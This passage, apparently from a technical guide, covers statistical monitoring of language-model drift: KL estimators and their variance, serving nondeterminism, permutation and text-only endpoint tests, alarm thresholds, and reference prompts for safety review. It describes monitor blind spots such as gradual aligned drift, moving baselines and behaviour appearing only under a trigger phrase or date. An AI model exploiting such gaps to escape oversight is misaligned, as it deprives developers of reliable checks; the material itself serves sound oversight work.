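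The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can have higher variance than the plain log ratio, as a small example shows. The current checkpoint writes "A c" and "B c" half the time each. The vetted checkpoint writes "A c" a quarter of the time, "A d" half the time and "B c" a quarter of the time. Both of the current checkpoint's responses are twice as probable under it as under the vetted one, so the plain log ratio is always ln 2, or 0.693, and has no variance. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator always gives 0.144 for the first position. After A, the vetted checkpoint writes c only a third of the time, which adds ln 3, or 1.099. After B, both checkpoints always write c, which adds nothing. The total is therefore 1.242 or 0.144, which is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.549. In the plain log ratio, variation in the first token's term exactly cancels variation in the second's, but the Rao-Blackwellized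 estimator removes only the first.

Cases like this seem to be uncommon. Re and colleagues compared eight pairs of models and found that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had lower variance than the plain average for every pair. The plain average had lower variance on only 1.5% of 4,096 individual prompts overall, and on 12.3% of the Tülu-3 prompts. For KL over responses of up to 256 tokens, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator's variance was 0.86 of the plain average's for a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, 0.77 for Tülu-3 and 0.32 for Gemma-2. Between consecutive training iterations of Gemma-2 it was 0.06 to 0.11, so one response gave the same precision as 9 to 17 responses with the plain average. The reduction was largest where the models were closest, which suits drift monitoring.

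Their remedy is to blend the two estimators:

blend = plain − α · (plain − Rao-Blackwellized)

Setting α = 0 gives the plain average, and α = 1 gives the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. Re and colleagues fit α on one part of the sample and apply it to another, which avoids introducing bias. On the prompts where the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had done worse, fitting α lowered the median variance from 1.134 to 0.974 times that of the plain average. For most monitoring, the unblended estimator is good enough.

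### The GPT-2 experiment

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model already trained to write film reviews. They trained a copy further with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive review in each pair as the preferred one. The prompts were the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews, and the copy wrote 4,000 responses to each. In monitoring terms, the copy is the current checkpoint and the original is the vetted one, so the figures estimate sequence-level KL(current‖vetted).

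| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, as Schulman proposed | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, fitted coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, but they look too small for a single response. By the rule that the variance is about twice the KL, a KL of 6.76 implies a variance of about 13.5 and a standard deviation of 3.7. Dividing 3.7 by the square root of 512 gives 0.16, so the table evidently shows the standard deviation of an average over all 512 prompts. This also suggests that the rule worked well here, even though the shift was far from small. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator roughly halved the variance, a larger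 reduction than Re and colleagues found for their GPT-2 pair.

The control variate estimator is unbiased in exact arithmetic, but in practice it underestimated the divergence by 0.48 nats, and its estimates varied 16 times as widely as those of the plain average. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in the ratio Q(y)/P(y), and report that the variance of the ratio can be unbounded for some prompts. The newly trained model rarely writes the negative reviews that its predecessor often wrote, so the few it does write have very large ratios.

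Rarity alone could also explain much of the bias. For the estimate to fall to 6.28, the sampled ratios must have averaged 0.52 instead of 1. This would happen if about half of the older model's probability lay on reviews that the newer model almost never writes. Multiplying the control variate by a coefficient fitted on 1,000 samples stopped the instability but left the estimator no better than the plain average.

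### How many responses

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of one observation divided by the square root of the number of observations. Suppose the true sequence-level KL is 0.05 nats and the developer wants a standard error of 10% of that, or 0.005. The log ratio has a variance of about 0.1, so the plain average needs 0.1 / 0.005², or 4,000 responses. If the developer wants two standard errors to be within 10% of the true KL, it needs 16,000.

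A standard error of 10% of the KL takes about 200/KL responses, with the KL in nats. A KL of 0.005 takes 40,000 responses, a KL of 0.5 takes 400, and a KL of 3 takes 67, so the plain average needs the most responses when the model has barely changed. If the variance ratios that Re and colleagues measured apply, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator would cut the 4,000 responses needed at a KL of 0.05 to about 3,400 for a pair like their GPT-2 models and to between 240 and 440 for a pair like their consecutive Gemma-2 iterations.

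This arithmetic assumes that the drift consists of many small changes, and it fails when one rare token changes a lot. When a token's probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, KL(current‖vetted) was 0.082 nats, so the rule gives a variance of 0.16 and a sample of about 2,400 responses. The actual variance is 0.84, because nearly all of the divergence comes from one draw in a hundred, and the plain average needs about 12,500 responses. The control variate still needs about 9,900. A sample of 300 would miss the token 5% of the time. If the change is at the first token, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator measures it with no sampling error, because it uses the token's probability directly from the distribution. This is the best reason to use it in a safety monitor.

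### Stored continuations

The developer samples responses from the vetted checkpoint once, when it passes review, and stores the text along with its probabilities. Each later checkpoint then only has to score the stored text, which takes one forward pass per response. Sampling new responses from every checkpoint would take more compute and add new sampling noise each time.

Reusing the same stored continuations also makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise. Suppose the estimate was 0.050 nats last month and 0.055 this month, from 4,000 responses each time. With fresh samples, each estimate has a variance of 0.1/4,000, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.007, so the rise of 0.005 is less than one standard error. With stored continuations, the vetted checkpoint's probabilities cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, which leaves the average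 log ratio between the two newer checkpoints on the same text. If those checkpoints are 0.005 nats apart, this log ratio has a variance of about 0.01, and the difference has a standard error of 0.0016, so the same rise is about three standard errors.

The drawback is that any peculiarity of the stored sample carries over from one update to the next. If the 4,000 responses contain too few of the kind on which the model has changed, every later estimate will be too low, and repeating the measurement on the same responses will not reveal the error. The remedy is to store more responses, which the vetted checkpoint only has to generate once.

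Stored continuations can only be used to estimate KL(vetted‖current), which barely changes when the model picks up new behavior. A sensible approach is therefore to score them after every update to track the trend, and to sample fresh responses from the current checkpoint before each release to estimate KL(current‖vetted).

Reweighting makes it possible to estimate both directions from one store of responses. Weighting each stored response in proportion to its probability under the current checkpoint divided by its probability under the vetted one makes the average log ratio an estimate of KL(current‖vetted). But the weights become very uneven as the models separate. If the log ratios follow a bell curve, 4,000 stored responses are worth about 3,600 fresh ones at a KL of 0.05 nats and about 10 at a KL of 3 nats. Reweighting also misses any behaviour that never appears in the store.

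### Text from neither model

All of these formulas assume that the first-named model wrote the text, but the developer may score human-written reference answers, another model's outputs, or text sampled at a different temperature. PyTorch's library function *k3_kl_token_estimate* applies the control-variate formula to each token. Its documentation warns that the result on such text is still never negative but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

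Suppose the three-token example uses reference answers in which A, B and C appear with frequencies 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The average log ratio of current to vetted is then −0.111, however many answers the developer scores, and the control-variate formula gives 0.024. The true KL(current‖vetted) is 0.047 and KL(vetted‖current) is 0.040. The developer can recognize the mistake from a persistently negative average log ratio, because KL divergence is never negative, but the small positive result from the control-variate formula looks reasonable.

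Mixing up the two models causes a similar error. If the text comes from the vetted checkpoint but the developer computes the log ratio as current over vetted, the plain average converges to −0.040, which is KL(vetted‖current) with the wrong sign. The control-variate formula converges to 0.030, which is not the KL in either direction. Logging the plain average alongside any estimator that cannot go negative helps catch this mistake.

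Training logs contain a subtler version of the problem. Developers often reuse responses that a slightly older version of the model wrote, and weight them to correct for the difference. According to Amini and colleagues, the usual estimate in open-source libraries that train this way also uses the older version's probabilities, instead of the current model's, in the log ratio. The estimate is therefore lower than the model's KL from the reference model by the KL between the model and that older version. For this reason, and because the prompts come from the training data rather than the reference set, a developer can't simply copy the KL from a training dashboard into a drift report.

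### Variation between prompts and between responses

An average over the reference set has two sources of error. Responses to the same prompt differ from one another, and drift differs from prompt to prompt. With m prompts and n responses to each, the variance of the average is

(variance between prompts) / m + (variance between responses to one prompt) / (m · n)

Suppose the average KL is 0.05 nats, the variance between responses is 0.1, and the true KL has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. A budget of 4,000 responses then gives these standard errors:

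| Prompts × responses | From responses | From prompts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 100 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 400 × 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 4,000 × 1 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Which error matters depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether the model has drifted further *on these prompts* since last month, only the error from responses counts, because the prompts are the same both times. If the developer wants to know how far the model has drifted on users' requests in general, the combined error applies, because the reference set is itself a sample. An analyst who treats the 4,000 responses in the first row as independent would report a standard error of about 0.005, less than a third of the correct figure. For general claims, it is better to sample more prompts than more responses per prompt, although the number of prompts needed depends on how the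 developer chooses them.

The standard deviations in the GPT-2 experiment measure only variation between responses, because every repetition used the same 512 prompts. They don't show how much the 6.76 figure would change with a different set of film reviews.

Estimating the two variances separately requires at least two responses per prompt. The spread of responses around each prompt's average gives the variance between responses. The variance of the prompt averages, minus the variance between responses divided by n, gives the variance between prompts.

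Estimates for individual prompts need much more data. With ten responses, the plain average for a prompt at 0.05 nats has a standard error of 0.1, twice the quantity it estimates. If all 400 prompts had drifted equally, the highest estimate would still be around 0.35 nats by chance. A reviewer who reads the responses with the highest divergence, as recommended earlier, might then be reading responses that rank high only because of noise. This is another reason to use the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, or to draw a second set of responses and check that the same prompts rank highest.

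### Interfaces that return only the top tokens

An outside reviewer may not have the weights, and some interfaces return the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens at each position, which rules out an exact token-level KL. The plain average needs only the probability of each sampled token under both models, but one of these is missing if the token falls outside either model's list.

One option is to merge all unlisted tokens into a single "other" outcome. Merging outcomes never raises the KL, so the result is a lower bound, but it can be loose. Suppose both checkpoints give token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.3. The vetted checkpoint gives C and D probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03, and the current one gives them 0.01 and 0.09. KL(current‖vetted) is 0.079 nats. An interface that returns only the top two tokens gives the same list and leaves the same remainder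 of 0.1 for both checkpoints, so the bound is zero. A safety reviewer wants to see rare tokens that become more common, but these are the tokens most likely to be missing from the list.

Rescaling the listed probabilities to sum to 1 is worse because the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true KL. Suppose tokens A and B both start at 0.10, with the other 0.80 spread thinly over many tokens, and the current checkpoint changes only A, to 0.19, and B, to 0.01. The true KL(current‖vetted) is 0.099 nats, but rescaling gives 0.495.

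Training systems have a similar problem, since storing the full distribution for every generated token takes a lot of space. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several smaller records. Keeping the top tokens and merging the rest changes the quantity being optimized by an amount the paper calculates exactly. The gradient is still exact if the merged remainder is a single token. Drawing a few extra tokens from the model at each position and keeping their log probabilities preserves the gradient on average. These extra tokens take little compute because the model does not continue the text after them. A reviewer who can score chosen tokens under both models could use the same approach, averaging several log ratios at each position instead of using one.

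*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) combines the two approaches. It sums over the top tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a sampled token, which can be the token the model wrote or a separate draw from outside the list. Both choices give the same estimate on average. The separate draw has no more variance, provided that it selects each unlisted token at least as often as ordinary sampling would. The token the model wrote is the practical choice for a reviewer working through an interface. In the example with C and D, it would recover the missing 0.079 nats on average, but only about one draw in ten would contribute anything.

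### Rounding

Even with full access, numerical errors are a problem when the two checkpoints are nearly identical. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, showed that 32-bit arithmetic can distort all three estimators in Schulman's post, or make them return zero for models that differ. Near −10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart, so two log probabilities that differ by less than that can round to the same value before the subtraction. The exact token-level sum can also be inaccurate, because it adds positive and negative terms that are much larger than their total, and small errors in those terms may not cancel.

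For sampled tokens, Amos mainly recommends changing the order of the subtractions. A log probability is a raw score minus a normalizing term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. He first subtracts one model's raw score from the other's, then does the same with the normalizing terms, which preserves small differences that the usual order loses. For the exact sum, he rewrites each term so that it cannot be negative. That version can overflow when the distributions are far apart, so a monitor that handles both small and large drift would need to switch between formulas. Doing the final arithmetic in 64-bit precision is simpler and usually enough.

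If rounding removes a difference between two models' scores, no formula can recover it. Many systems keep raw scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that spaces numbers between 16 and 32 at intervals of 0.125. At a token-level KL of 0.01 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so rounding can introduce errors nearly as large as the drift itself. Developers should convert the scores to a higher precision before saving them or, better, compute the model's last layer at that precision.

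## Separating real change from serving noise

If a developer sends the same prompt twice to the vetted checkpoint on an ordinary server, rounding usually makes the two next-token distributions differ slightly. The measured KL is then above zero even though nobody has trained the model further, so the developer has to know how large this effect is before interpreting a drift figure.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

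Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to compute each token, and the order depends on how the server divides the work.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size varies with traffic. Kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU), split sums differently at different batch sizes. The same batch gives identical results every time, but users can't control who else is sending requests.

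A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels rewritten to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

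Hardware and software can also change a model's output probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found different probabilities when one system ran a model on a single GPU and another split it across four. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for checking that a provider runs the model it claims to run, identifies a cause specific to mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only some parts of the network, and the choice of parts can depend on other requests in the batch. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) identifies quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory, as another cause.

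Averaging over many requests reduces the effect of batch size, which varies between requests, but not the effect of quantization, which shifts the probabilities the same way every time. To measure the effect of training on a model reviewed at 16 bits but now served at 8, a developer should run the vetted checkpoint at 8 bits too. Comparing the vetted checkpoint at 16 and 8 bits measures the effect of quantization separately.

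### How large the noise is

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each exam question 50 times on four models and four types of GPU, in batches of 2 to 16. They recorded the ten most probable tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and for about 1% it varied by as much as 5 points.

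Nearly all the large variations were in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The raw scores fluctuated by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the softmax shrinks the effect when a probability is near 0 or 1. A reference prompt with one obvious answer will therefore have a lower noise floor than one with several plausible openings. Larger batches increased the variation, while the type of GPU and the size of the model made little difference. These figures probably understate the noise in large deployed models, because every test ran on a single GPU.

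A 5-point range in a token's probability corresponds to a substantial KL. If a token has a probability of 0.475 in one run and 0.525 in another, with a single alternative, the KL between the runs is 0.005 nats. Average KL is lower. Thinking Machines measured about 0.001, with occasional spikes, between the software that generated a model's responses and the software that trained it. If that figure is per token, as is usual in training logs, it adds up to 0.3 nats over a 300-token response, and the 0.023 nats per token that Yao and colleagues measured with a compressed cache is more than 20 times the Thinking Machines figure.

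The average can hide rare but extreme disagreements. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in token probability between generation and training software was small, but that the largest reached 1.0, meaning one system gave a probability near 1 to a token that the other gave a probability near 0. Noise also depends on number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token fluctuated several times less in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits, than in the more common bfloat16.

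### Measuring the noise floor

Developers have to measure the noise floor on their own system. They run the vetted checkpoint on the reference set twice, at different times, under ordinary serving conditions, and compute the KL between the two runs exactly as in a drift measurement. The average over many such pairs is the noise floor, and the spread shows how far a single reading can stray from it. Sending an identical batch twice to one idle machine would give a floor of exactly zero, which would understate the noise in a busy service.

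KL is never negative, so the average of many noisy KL values approaches the noise floor instead of zero. Averaging each token's log probability over several runs before computing the KL lowers that floor. If the KL between two single runs of the vetted checkpoint is 0.001 nats, the KL between the averages of two sets of ten runs will be about 0.0001, provided the noise is independent between runs.

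Small divergences from unrelated causes approximately add. If the noise floor is 0.001 nats and the current checkpoint's measured divergence from the vetted one is 0.003, about 0.002 is drift. The developer can subtract the floor but should also report it, since an estimate of 0.002 is much less convincing when the floor is 0.02.

Including more conditions in the floor accounts for more normal variation but can hide real changes. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold from a calibration set of runs they consider acceptable. When that set included both A100 and H200 GPUs, normal variation for one Qwen model became so wide that a temperature of 1.1 was hard to tell from 1.0. The change was easy to detect when both sides used H200s. For drift monitoring, it is better to run both checkpoints on the same hardware than to widen the floor to cover every machine.

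Serving software also changes over time. If the developer stored the vetted checkpoint's probabilities a year ago, a comparison with them now also reflects the effects of a year of software upgrades. The developer can remove these effects by rescoring the stored continuations with the vetted checkpoint on today's software, which requires only one more pass.

### The permutation test

An outside reviewer may have no second copy of the vetted checkpoint, only a record of how an endpoint (the address through which customers reach a model) behaved earlier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a permutation test to compare such records.

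1. Send the same prompt N times to each version of the model. Ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Interfaces that provide these return between 5 and 20.
2. If a token appears in some lists but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest log probability in that list, since the missing token can't have a higher one.
3. For each version, average each token's log probability over the N requests.
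4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. This is the test statistic.
5. Pool all 2N responses, shuffle them, split them into two groups of N, and compute the statistic again. Repeat many times.
6. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one.

If nothing has changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, so shuffling them should fairly often give a statistic as large as the original. A small p-value means that few shuffles did.

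Suppose a token's log probability is −1.00, −1.02, −0.99 and −1.01 in four requests last month, and −1.06, −1.04, −1.07 and −1.05 in four requests this month. The averages differ by 0.05. There are 70 ways to divide eight values into two labelled groups of four, and only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. This is the lowest p-value possible with four requests per month. Ten requests per month would allow 184,756 splits and a p-value as low as 0.00001.

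The test is valid for any noise distribution, but only if the responses are interchangeable when the model is unchanged. If the first ten requests were sent together at a busy hour and the second ten at a quiet one, the difference in batch size could produce a small p-value. Spreading the requests over the day reduces this problem.

The statistic gives every listed token equal weight, so it is not a KL divergence. A shift in a token with probability one in a million counts as much as the same proportional shift in a token with probability 0.6. Equal weighting helps detect small changes, but a developer can't convert the result into nats of drift. A developer who has both checkpoints can keep the shuffling and use the average KL over the reference set as the statistic instead.

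### How small a change it detects

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure sensitivity. It creates 58 variants of a model, each made by fine-tuning the model, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them, in amounts from tiny to drastic. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants, and mixed the test prompts with other traffic to create realistic noise. Each test compared ten responses from the original model with ten from a variant.

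Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that a test on an altered model gives a larger statistic than a test on an unaltered one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

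The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so the benchmark does not clearly show that log-probability tracking is more accurate, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking also reliably detected smaller changes. It could detect when one weight in 1,024 was missing, while the algebra test needed about one in 16 to be missing and Model Equality Testing needed half.

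The prompt was the single letter "x", and the method could detect one step of fine-tuning on one conversation. This is plausible because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all of a model's weights, so training on any subject slightly shifts the probabilities of the first token after any prompt. The method was much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step.

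Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes were in models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a change. Two of the companies they contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details, though Nebius, one of those two, said it changes its systems regularly.

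The live alarm compared each 24-hour window with the one before, and went off only if the statistic was both above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This strict rule keeps false alarms rare across 189 endpoints, but it would miss most of the small changes that the method detected in laboratory tests on TinyChange.

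### Tests that need only the text

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities, so a reviewer has only the responses for the rest.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two sets of sampled responses by counting the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If responses match others from their own set more often than they match responses from the other set, the two models probably differ. A permutation test, or repeated sampling from the reference model, turns the gap into a p-value. With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance of detecting a real change. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected that a model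 had been trained on computer code, even when the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as a different company's model would have been. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test less reliable. It rarely detected quantization of a smaller model, and it sometimes measured large distances between copies of one model on different serving software, which could make an honest provider look dishonest.

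*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which samples 800 short responses to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. It converts each response into a list of numbers representing its content, then applies a permutation test to the distances between two sets of these lists. In controlled trials, it immediately detected a new model family, a new version, a change of serving software and a switch to 8-bit weights. It took 18 rounds to detect a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6.

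Sampled text contains less information than probabilities because each response shows only one token at each position. If a token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31, its log probability rises by 0.033 in every request, but the token appears in only one more response per hundred on average. A developer who has the weights has no reason to use a text-only test except to check the product that users receive.

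### Statistical significance and importance

A small p-value is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show whether the change matters. After a weight update, the output distribution is almost certainly different, so with enough requests the p-value will fall below any chosen threshold. The size of the divergence relative to the noise floor is therefore more useful than the p-value.

Some of the statistically significant changes in the live audits were harmless. When the Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A model served by another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm at almost every check in November 2025. An unstable service is worth knowing about, but such frequent alarms would hide a change in the weights.

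Larger distances are only loosely related to worse performance. Among the providers that Gao and colleagues tested on coding problems, the distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but equally inaccurate, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the model's behavior is unchanged, particularly when the only prompt is a single letter, which cannot reveal whether the model has begun to answer requests it used to refuse.

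### Setting a threshold

No published threshold appears to be tied to harm. Chauvin and colleagues use 12 standard deviations to limit false alarms, and Karvonen and colleagues use their thresholds to separate acceptable serving configurations from unacceptable ones. The closest to a tolerance based on consequences is a ±5% limit on generated financial figures, which *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) cites from earlier work. That limit applies to the accuracy of numbers in a report and has no equivalent in nats.

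The noise floor sets a lower limit for any alarm threshold. Suppose 200 comparisons of the vetted checkpoint with itself average 0.0010 nats with a standard deviation of 0.0003. An alarm at 0.0019, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely go off by chance if the readings follow a bell curve. The readings may not follow one, given the occasional spikes in Thinking Machines' measurements, so the 99th percentile of the actual readings is a safer threshold. With only 100 comparisons, this percentile would depend on the one or two largest readings.

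An alarm set just above the noise floor would go off after almost every real update, so it can confirm that an update reached production but can't help decide whether to repeat the review. The developer's own history is probably the best available evidence for that decision. If reviewers examined 20 past updates and accepted those that measured up to 0.02 nats, an update at 0.08 is outside their experience, and someone should read the responses before it ships. Choosing the threshold is still a judgement, and an update below it could contain a serious change on a few prompts.

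### False alarms from repeated checks

If the model never changes, a daily check at the 1% level gives about 3.7 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one is 97% if the checks are independent. Hourly checks on 189 endpoints at the same level would produce about 45 false alarms a day, which is why Chauvin and colleagues chose such a strict rule.

The same problem arises within a single check if the developer tests each prompt separately. With 400 prompts, about four will have p-values below 0.01 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% level by the number of tests, so each prompt would need a p-value below 0.000025. Gao and colleagues used this correction to combine their three sets of prompts. For 365 daily checks, the corrected level is about 0.00003. This keeps the chance of any false alarm that year below 1% but delays the detection of small changes.

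The Stability Monitor accumulates evidence over time using e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. A p-value can be converted to an e-value with the formula 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The monitor multiplies successive e-values and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 100. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

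 That is the textbook form of the method; Leshin and colleagues say only that their threshold is predetermined.

Accumulating evidence over several days helps detect small, persistent changes. A p-value of 0.05 would not trigger a daily alarm at the 1% level, but it converts to an e-value of about 2.2, and six such days in a row give a product of 125. The guarantee requires each day's test to be valid regardless of earlier results. Comparing every new sample with the same stored baseline sample weakens this guarantee, because an unusual baseline will lower every later p-value. A developer who still has the vetted checkpoint can avoid this problem by drawing a new sample from it for each check.

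Chauvin and colleagues suggest the CUSUM chart, another established method, for future work. It keeps a running total of how far each reading exceeds its expected value plus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. With the noise floor above, an allowance of 0.0002 nats and an alarm at a total of 0.001, a lasting rise from 0.0010 to 0.0014 would trigger the alarm after about six days, even though a single reading of 0.0014 would look like ordinary noise.

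### Drift over many updates

As the three-token example showed, a series of small updates can add up to a drift that comparisons with the previous checkpoint miss. The total depends on whether the updates shift the probabilities in the same direction. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved in a given direction. If ten updates each have a KL of 0.001 nats from the one before and all shift the probabilities the same way, the total distance is ten times that of one update, so the KL from the vetted checkpoint is about 0.1 nats. If their directions are unrelated, the squared distances add, and the total KL is about 0.01 nats.

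The ten readings between consecutive checkpoints are the same whether the updates are unrelated or aligned, and each is about as large as the serving noise that Thinking Machines measured. They sum to 0.01, which matches the KL divergence between the first and last checkpoints if the updates are unrelated but is only a tenth of it if they are aligned.

Real updates probably fall somewhere in between. If the average correlation between the directions of any two updates is r, then n updates of k nats each add up to about

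n · k · (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With r = 0.1, ten updates of 0.001 nats each add up to 0.019 nats, not much more than ten unrelated updates would. A hundred add up to about 1.1 nats, compared with 0.1 for unrelated updates, although the approximation is rough at that size. A weak but consistent push therefore matters more the longer training continues. Training on user feedback could easily create such a push, since users tend to reward the same things from week to week.

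Both live monitors described above move their point of comparison. Chauvin and colleagues' alarm compares adjacent windows, so a gradual change may never produce a large enough difference between them to trigger it. The Stability Monitor keeps its baseline until it declares a change, then adopts the latest sample as the new one. This clearly records when an endpoint changed, but after the first declared change the monitor no longer measures the distance from the original model. A developer can keep such a monitor for sudden faults and also compare the current checkpoint with the vetted one after each update. A new checkpoint should replace the vetted one only after passing its own review.

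## Choosing reference prompts

Chauvin and colleagues detected one step of fine-tuning on one conversation using only the letter "x" as the prompt. They tried 16 prompts, ranging from one or two tokens to 33, and the longest raised the AUC by only about one point over the shortest. Almost any prompt will show that the weights have changed, but it gives almost no information about where the behaviour changed. An update that shortens the model's answers could shift the probabilities after "x" as much as one that makes it willing to explain how to build a weapon.

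A few arbitrary reference prompts are enough to detect that a model has changed. Most of the difficulty is in locating the change, which takes many prompts spread over the kinds of request that matter.

### Prompts chosen for sensitivity

An observer who sees only text can pick prompts that make small changes visible. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses "border inputs", prompts after which two next tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose their raw scores are equal and an update raises one by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51%, a change that would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.05, it rises to 73%. The method finds such prompts by sampling alone. On the TinyChange benchmark, it performed about as well as methods that read log probabilities and cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best text-only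 method.

Prompts that leave the top tokens nearly tied are less useful to a developer who has the full distributions. The same shift in raw scores produces about 25 times more KL at an even tie than where one token has a probability of 99%, but serving noise also shifts the raw scores, so the noise floor rises too. Near ties can also occur after prompts on any subject, so these prompts do not help locate a change.

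### Where the prompts come from

Real traffic is the obvious source of reference prompts because it contains what users ask in roughly the proportions they ask it, but it can miss a change completely. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. They ran two automated methods for describing how models differ on responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. Both methods found shorter, less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption. It did appear when the researchers asked the model questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" to check that the fine-tuning had worked.

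The methods probably missed the fine-tuned model's assumption about the user's gender because of the WildChat prompts. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as suitable for bringing out such an assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each of the 57 from the original and the fine-tuned model, and under 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user. They repeated the test with 513 prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000 and again found no significant difference, although well-chosen questions did reveal one.

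Prompts that a reviewer writes or picks by hand can target worrying behaviour directly, such as requests for malware, questions from someone in a medical emergency, or attempts to extract another person's data. The original safety review is a good source, since reviewers approved the model's behaviour on those prompts. But someone has to think of the behaviour first, which gives up part of KL's advantage over benchmarks, so a sensible set also includes prompts that were not chosen with a particular behaviour in mind. Even then, no fixed set can reveal behaviour that appears only under conditions its prompts do not contain, such as a particular phrase or date.

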